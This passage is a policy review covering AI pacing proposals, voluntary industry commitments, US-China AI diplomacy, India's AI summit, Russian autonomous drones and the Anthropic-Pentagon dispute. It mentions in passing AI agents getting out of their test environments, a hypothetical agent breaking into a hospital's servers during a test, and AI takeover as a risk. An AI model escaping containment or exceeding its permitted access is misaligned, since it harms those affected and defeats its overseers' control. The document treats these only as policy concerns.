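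Castro worried that state AI laws would slow progress. That worry applies less to incident reporting than to most other rules, because a report does not delay a product. It applies much more to the pre-deployment oversight that Public Citizen wants, and to proposals to slow development itself.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The August panel also discussed the role of lab employees as de facto regulators. Employees had exercised that role in July by issuing a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world choose the pace of automated AI development.

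The signatories wrote that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might advance capabilities faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Governments and companies may then need more time, and at present they have no good way to get it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though much of the coverage implied a stronger request. Ilya Sutskever, one of the signatories who added a comment, wants the tools for this built before anyone needs them. Another, Shengjia Zhao, thinks pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

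The letter appeals to the government because of competition. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the standard game theory example in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An outside authority can change this by binding all the companies at once.

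On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase in an essay with a three-part plan. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

### Will agreement change anything?

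CSIS published Mehta's response on September 17. Its title noted that the industry was "coalescing" on pacing and asked, "Will It Actually Change Anything?"

There were good reasons to doubt that AI development would slow. In August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, but the pause was voluntary and the company could end it when it chose. CSIS covered the pause on *The AI Policy Podcast* on August 20. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

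Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the people making the promise. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepted that Amodei was worried but noted that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, to the supervision of banks. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. METR can publish a damning report but cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

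Karpf's objection is strong against self-regulation but weaker against what the companies had asked for, which by Parekh's account was for the government to enforce the slowdown on everyone. Parekh writes that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. These actions show that the administration has power over the companies, whatever it thinks of regulation.

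People who endorse pacing may not mean the same thing by it, and the lack of a definition makes it easy for chief executives to agree to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing the speed of development, from a pause, which stops it. But he writes that no one knows how pacing would work in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that would never appear and opponents can attack plans that nobody holds. He fears that policymakers will rush to adopt a flawed version if nobody prepares a better one.

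The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, twelve days after Mehta asked his question. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

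Something did change after the companies agreed, though it is only loosely related to pacing. Outside auditors could find the kind of weakness that let agents out of their test environments, and deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But these commitments do not slow development, and even Nvidia could sign up to them, although its chief executive had rejected pacing. Karpf's point about penalties also applies to them.

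Legislation would answer Karpf better, and Anthropic has started to write some. Mehta and his co-host, Nicole Errera, discussed the company's draft safety bill on the podcast on October 29, in an episode whose title also mentions AI cyber incidents piling up. Amodei then set out principles for AI legislation in a second essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing itself. The evaluators would help with the problem in the Australian case, because they would already be inside OpenAI and would not have to wait for the company to report. But a company that drafts the rules for its own industry also gets the first say on definitions and exemptions.

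The speed limit would probably be the hardest of these to write into law, since Congress would have to decide what to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. In response to the fear of losing to China, it argues that slower American progress at the frontier would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to copy or steal. China could still gain, but by less, and the argument assumes that China depends heavily on American models.

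In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose measuring computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide it, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would move some of it from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, research on capabilities falls from 64 percent of a company's computing power to 19 percent. An auditor can check a share of computing power more easily than a model's level of capability, and the company could still earn money from the chips it moved to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in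 place.

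## Diplomacy with China and India, and research on military AI

An American law on pacing would not bind Chinese companies, so a lasting slowdown would probably need some understanding with Beijing. Christopher Collins and Mehta published a report on AI diplomacy on September 21, three days before President Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) lists it as *The State of AI Global Governance and Its Implications for the U.S.-China Summit*. The report deals with both the forums where many countries discuss AI and direct talks between the two leading AI powers.

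The number of international AI forums was growing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) counts several big meetings in about six weeks. Frontier AI executives joined the leaders' discussions at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the first report of a new international scientific panel. China was preparing its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A meeting of 193 governments can spread information and set expectations, but it is badly suited to handling an emergency between two of them.

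Direct talks had begun in May, when Trump met Xi in Beijing. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the release of Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, seems to have alarmed American officials into opening a dialogue on guardrails. Williams, Mehta's co-author on the June commentary, wrote with Kuhu Badgi on May 20 that the Beijing meeting had revealed how little progress the two countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls.

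The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued for a further session in September, which it expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead for the United States. It wanted each side to share its worries about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, but it did not expect a treaty. Such a discussion would have put the speed of development on the agenda of the only two governments that could make moderating it work internationally.

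### What the summit produced

The September summit produced much less. The White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and Beijing did not immediately comment. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

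Trump and Xi may have agreed only to negotiate a channel, which is less than the announcement implied. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reported that the two sides had agreed only to continue their dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. It also quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

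Some analysts still thought it could matter more than the summit's tariff and coal deals, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). A quick way to explain an accident is most useful to rivals who distrust each other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's servers during a test, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for an attack.

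CSIS published its scholars' takeaways on September 28 and lists them among Mehta's work, so he was presumably one of the contributors. On November 23, Brookings held an event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two governments were moving forward with the formal dialogue and the emergency channel.

### Doubts about the talks

Many specialists had expected little agreement. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted the same in *AI Safety*, which the Center for European Policy Analysis published on the same day as the Collins-Mehta report, and they were largely right. Singer (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, noted before the May summit that earlier US-China dialogues on AI had failed, though he thought this one could be different.

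Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust and rivalry are fundamental, but argues that fragmented bureaucracies can waste even real political will. A leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define the thresholds for action, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorize the next step. The problem is worse in the United States, where the leadership of many agencies changes with each administration.

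This objection is hard to answer because it would apply even if both leaders were sincere. It also ties the summit to the case for incident reporting at home, since Washington can tell Beijing only about incidents it knows of. In the weeks before OpenAI reported its Australian breach, an American official with a direct line to Beijing could not have told Chinese officials about it. The kind of domestic reporting law Arnold wants and more staff at CAISI would both make the channel much more useful.

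Jeffrey Prescott was harsher about the leaders themselves, writing in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action, and that people may remember the summit as "a fatal blunder". His criticism assumes a better deal was available. According to Mills, Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and a president who rejects limits at home was unlikely to accept them from Xi. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had advised readers not to count on the two leaders but not to count them out either, which still seems about right for now.

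### The India summit

The center's work on India began with a conference in Washington on January 30, shortly before India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the annual global AI summits to take place in the Global South. The center organized the conference with CSIS's India program. The Wadhwani Foundation's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities* lists all the speakers.

Allen moderated a conversation between the French and Indian ambassadors, Laurent Bili and Vinay Kwatra, about the previous summit in Paris and the coming one in New Delhi. Mehta moderated the panel on global governance. Its speakers were Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, Russ Headlee of the State Department's cyberspace and digital policy bureau, and Shana Mansbach of Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit. On a third panel, about innovation in India, Rick Rossow of CSIS spoke with Khalil Gharbieh of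 Microsoft, David Weller of Google and Poornima Shenoy of an Indian business federation. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, gave a special address.

Romesh Wadhwani, who funded the center's founding, gave the keynote. He expects autonomous agents to transform economies and governments within five years, and he presented India as a leader in practical adoption, with light-touch regulation, its own AI infrastructure and a focus on retraining workers. Wadhwani also chairs SymphonyAI, an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in light regulation. The program included officials from three governments but no representatives of Indian workers or consumers, who would be affected by fast adoption.

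Mehta went on to the New Delhi summit in February. On the eve of the summit, he told Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, that it would broaden a conversation that a few countries had long dominated, and would give a voice to countries that AI affects deeply but that rarely help write the rules. The newspaper published his prediction after the summit. The center's podcast, which Allen still hosted, recorded an episode in New Delhi on the last day about whether India had met its goals.

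Mehta said the most advanced models now cost tens of billions of dollars, so most countries are unlikely to build them at scale and should apply existing models to their own problems. For India, he suggested agriculture, health and education, and he singled out translation because the country has many languages and already runs a public language platform called BHASHINI. He also wanted the Indian government to train its civil servants, hire people who understand the technology and revise its rules as it learned how they worked.

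This is sensible, but it leaves India dependent on models that foreign companies control. Wadhwani's emphasis on sovereign infrastructure suggests that some Indians would not be content with that. A country that uses AI in its hospitals and schools has a lot to lose if a supplier raises its prices or a foreign government restricts access.

Mehta repeated an argument about international rules that he had already made about the states. He argued that if every country has different AI rules, companies will face an enormous amount of compliance work, so governments should agree on baseline standards for safety, transparency and accountability. But a baseline, like Trahan's federal floor, would spare companies less work than Mehta implies.

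The larger obstacle was in Washington. In December Mehta had doubted that the United States could press other countries for common rules while it had no AI law of its own. By the autumn the administration did not seem to want common rules at all. Trump rejected global governance at the UN General Assembly, which Mehta and Errera covered in their October 1 podcast episode. He did so within days of the agreement with Xi, so he was more willing to deal with one rival than to join a system of shared standards.

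### How Russia uses AI in the war

Mehta hopes India can "act as a bridge" between rich countries and emerging markets. But Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) cites 2024 reporting that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. The shipments included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. India has not joined Western sanctions, so its companies could export legally under Indian law, although the United States has sanctioned some of them.

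The drone report is the second in a series on Russian military AI. The first, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the systems that carry information to commanders and orders to their units. Bondar used only open sources for both. She read official documents and leaders' statements, and monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed groups where engineers and volunteers discuss what works at the front. For the drone report she also interviewed Ukrainian military personnel and foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces.

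The Telegram channels are valuable because developers there discuss failures that a ministry would hide. But the developers may also exaggerate their successes, and Ukrainian soldiers are a party to the war, so Bondar checked the sources against one another.

She found that Russia had largely stopped prioritizing a single automated command system for the whole military. It had worked toward one since the early 2000s and written detailed standards for it, but the Soviet-era institutes in charge were better at hardware than software. Because of the war, Russia then shifted effort to smaller programs that connect drone operators with artillery and cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. A colonel in Russia's drone forces, who has reason to make them sound important, says drones now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions.

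Russia's military rates its AI for image and sensor analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but its AI for language processing at only 1 to 3. The weakness in language processing matters because commanders spend more than half of their planning time on paperwork. Bondar expects the military to adapt commercial language models to close the gap. Its developers already build on American, European and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

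The drone industry works much the same way. Civilian engineers and volunteers create designs, soldiers test them in combat, and the state pays to mass-produce the ones that succeed. Private drone schools spread new equipment and software faster than official training does. Bondar contrasts this with Kronshtadt, a company that depended on government contracts and had advertised coordinated swarms since 2021. She found no verifiable evidence that the military had ever fielded them, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

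### Has Russia fielded a fully autonomous weapon?

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to run AI software for perception and decisions. Observers also saw the drones fly where jamming blocks signals, choose targets without instructions and coordinate in groups. Bondar writes that Russia has kept deploying and changing the system despite civilian casualties.

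The missing control link is the strongest of this evidence, because a person cannot steer a drone that cannot receive commands. But it does not show how much people decided before launch, such as the area to search or the kind of target to attack. The judgment that a drone chose its own target is also an inference from its behavior, so "likely" is the right word. Bondar's skepticism about Kronshtadt makes the claim more credible, since she doesn't accept every Russian boast about autonomy. She also claims only that Russia has made some weapons independent at the front, not that it has automated its whole way of fighting.

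This finding also bears on the US-China talks. Bondar notes that China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible. A US-China agreement would not stop Russia, though China could pressure Russia because it depends on Chinese parts and computing equipment.

More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted from Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, and less than 9 percent came from Chinese companies. China serves mainly as a route for the parts, and shipments through China and Hong Kong grew after Western countries cut their direct exports. The parts that Russia's "sovereign" ecosystem still depends on are mostly ordinary commercial electronics, so the controls on advanced chips that Allen championed would not cover much of this trade.

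Bondar advises Washington to learn from Russia's methods without copying its systems. In the command report, she recommends judging new software by its effect in the field, collecting data from training and deployments so developers can improve the software quickly, and giving commercial developers access to realistic problems. In the drone report, she calls for a plan across civilian and military agencies, more support for companies that sell to both markets, test ranges with realistic jamming, and much more training.

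She makes a good case that speed and feedback have helped Russia more than grand plans. But some of the Russian figures she cites are targets, not results, such as 130,000 large drones a year and a tenfold or greater increase in computing capacity by 2030. Copying Russia's speed also carries a risk. She found that Russia kept refining an autonomous weapon after it had killed or injured civilians, yet none of the five recommendations in her drone report proposes limits on such weapons.

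Bondar, now a senior fellow, has continued the research. In April she described how Iran first supplied Russia with the technology for the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone, and later reportedly used Russian-made Gerans against the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that the two countries now learn from each other. She spoke at a September event on the Geran and discussed it with Mehta and Errera on the podcast in October. On October 7 she and Lilly Min-Chen Lee published *Learning Without Bleeding*, on China's lessons from the drone war in Ukraine. According to CSIS's *How Drone Innovation Reshapes the Battlefield in Ukraine with Kate Bondar*, she and Matt Mande have also written *Defining Autonomy*, and claim in its subtitle that software, not drones, will decide the next war.

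### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Autonomous weapons were also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

The podcast, still under Allen, covered the dispute on February 25. In its summary, CSIS describes the episode as giving the best arguments for either side and attributes no verdict to Allen. The episode also covered an ultimatum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two possible penalties. The government could designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricts the use of a company's products in defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies to meet defense needs.

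The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, and that an army that plans around a model can't risk the seller withdrawing it during a war. Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its models are unreliable, and that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else. The two penalties are also hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is too risky to use and using the act would imply that it is essential.

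The administration chose the label, and by March 11, when the podcast returned to the subject, Anthropic had filed lawsuits in response. The same episode discussed what the lawsuits and recent reporting revealed about how the United States had used Claude in the war in Iran. That use weakens the government's case, because officials who thought the model endangered the supply chain would presumably have kept it out of a war. They could reply that the problem was that they already depended on it.

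A judge ruled in August that the Pentagon could not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Mehta discussed the ruling on NPR on August 28. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and it does not settle who decides how the military may use a commercial model. Congress could settle that question by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law, so that those limits would not depend on the terms one company can negotiate.
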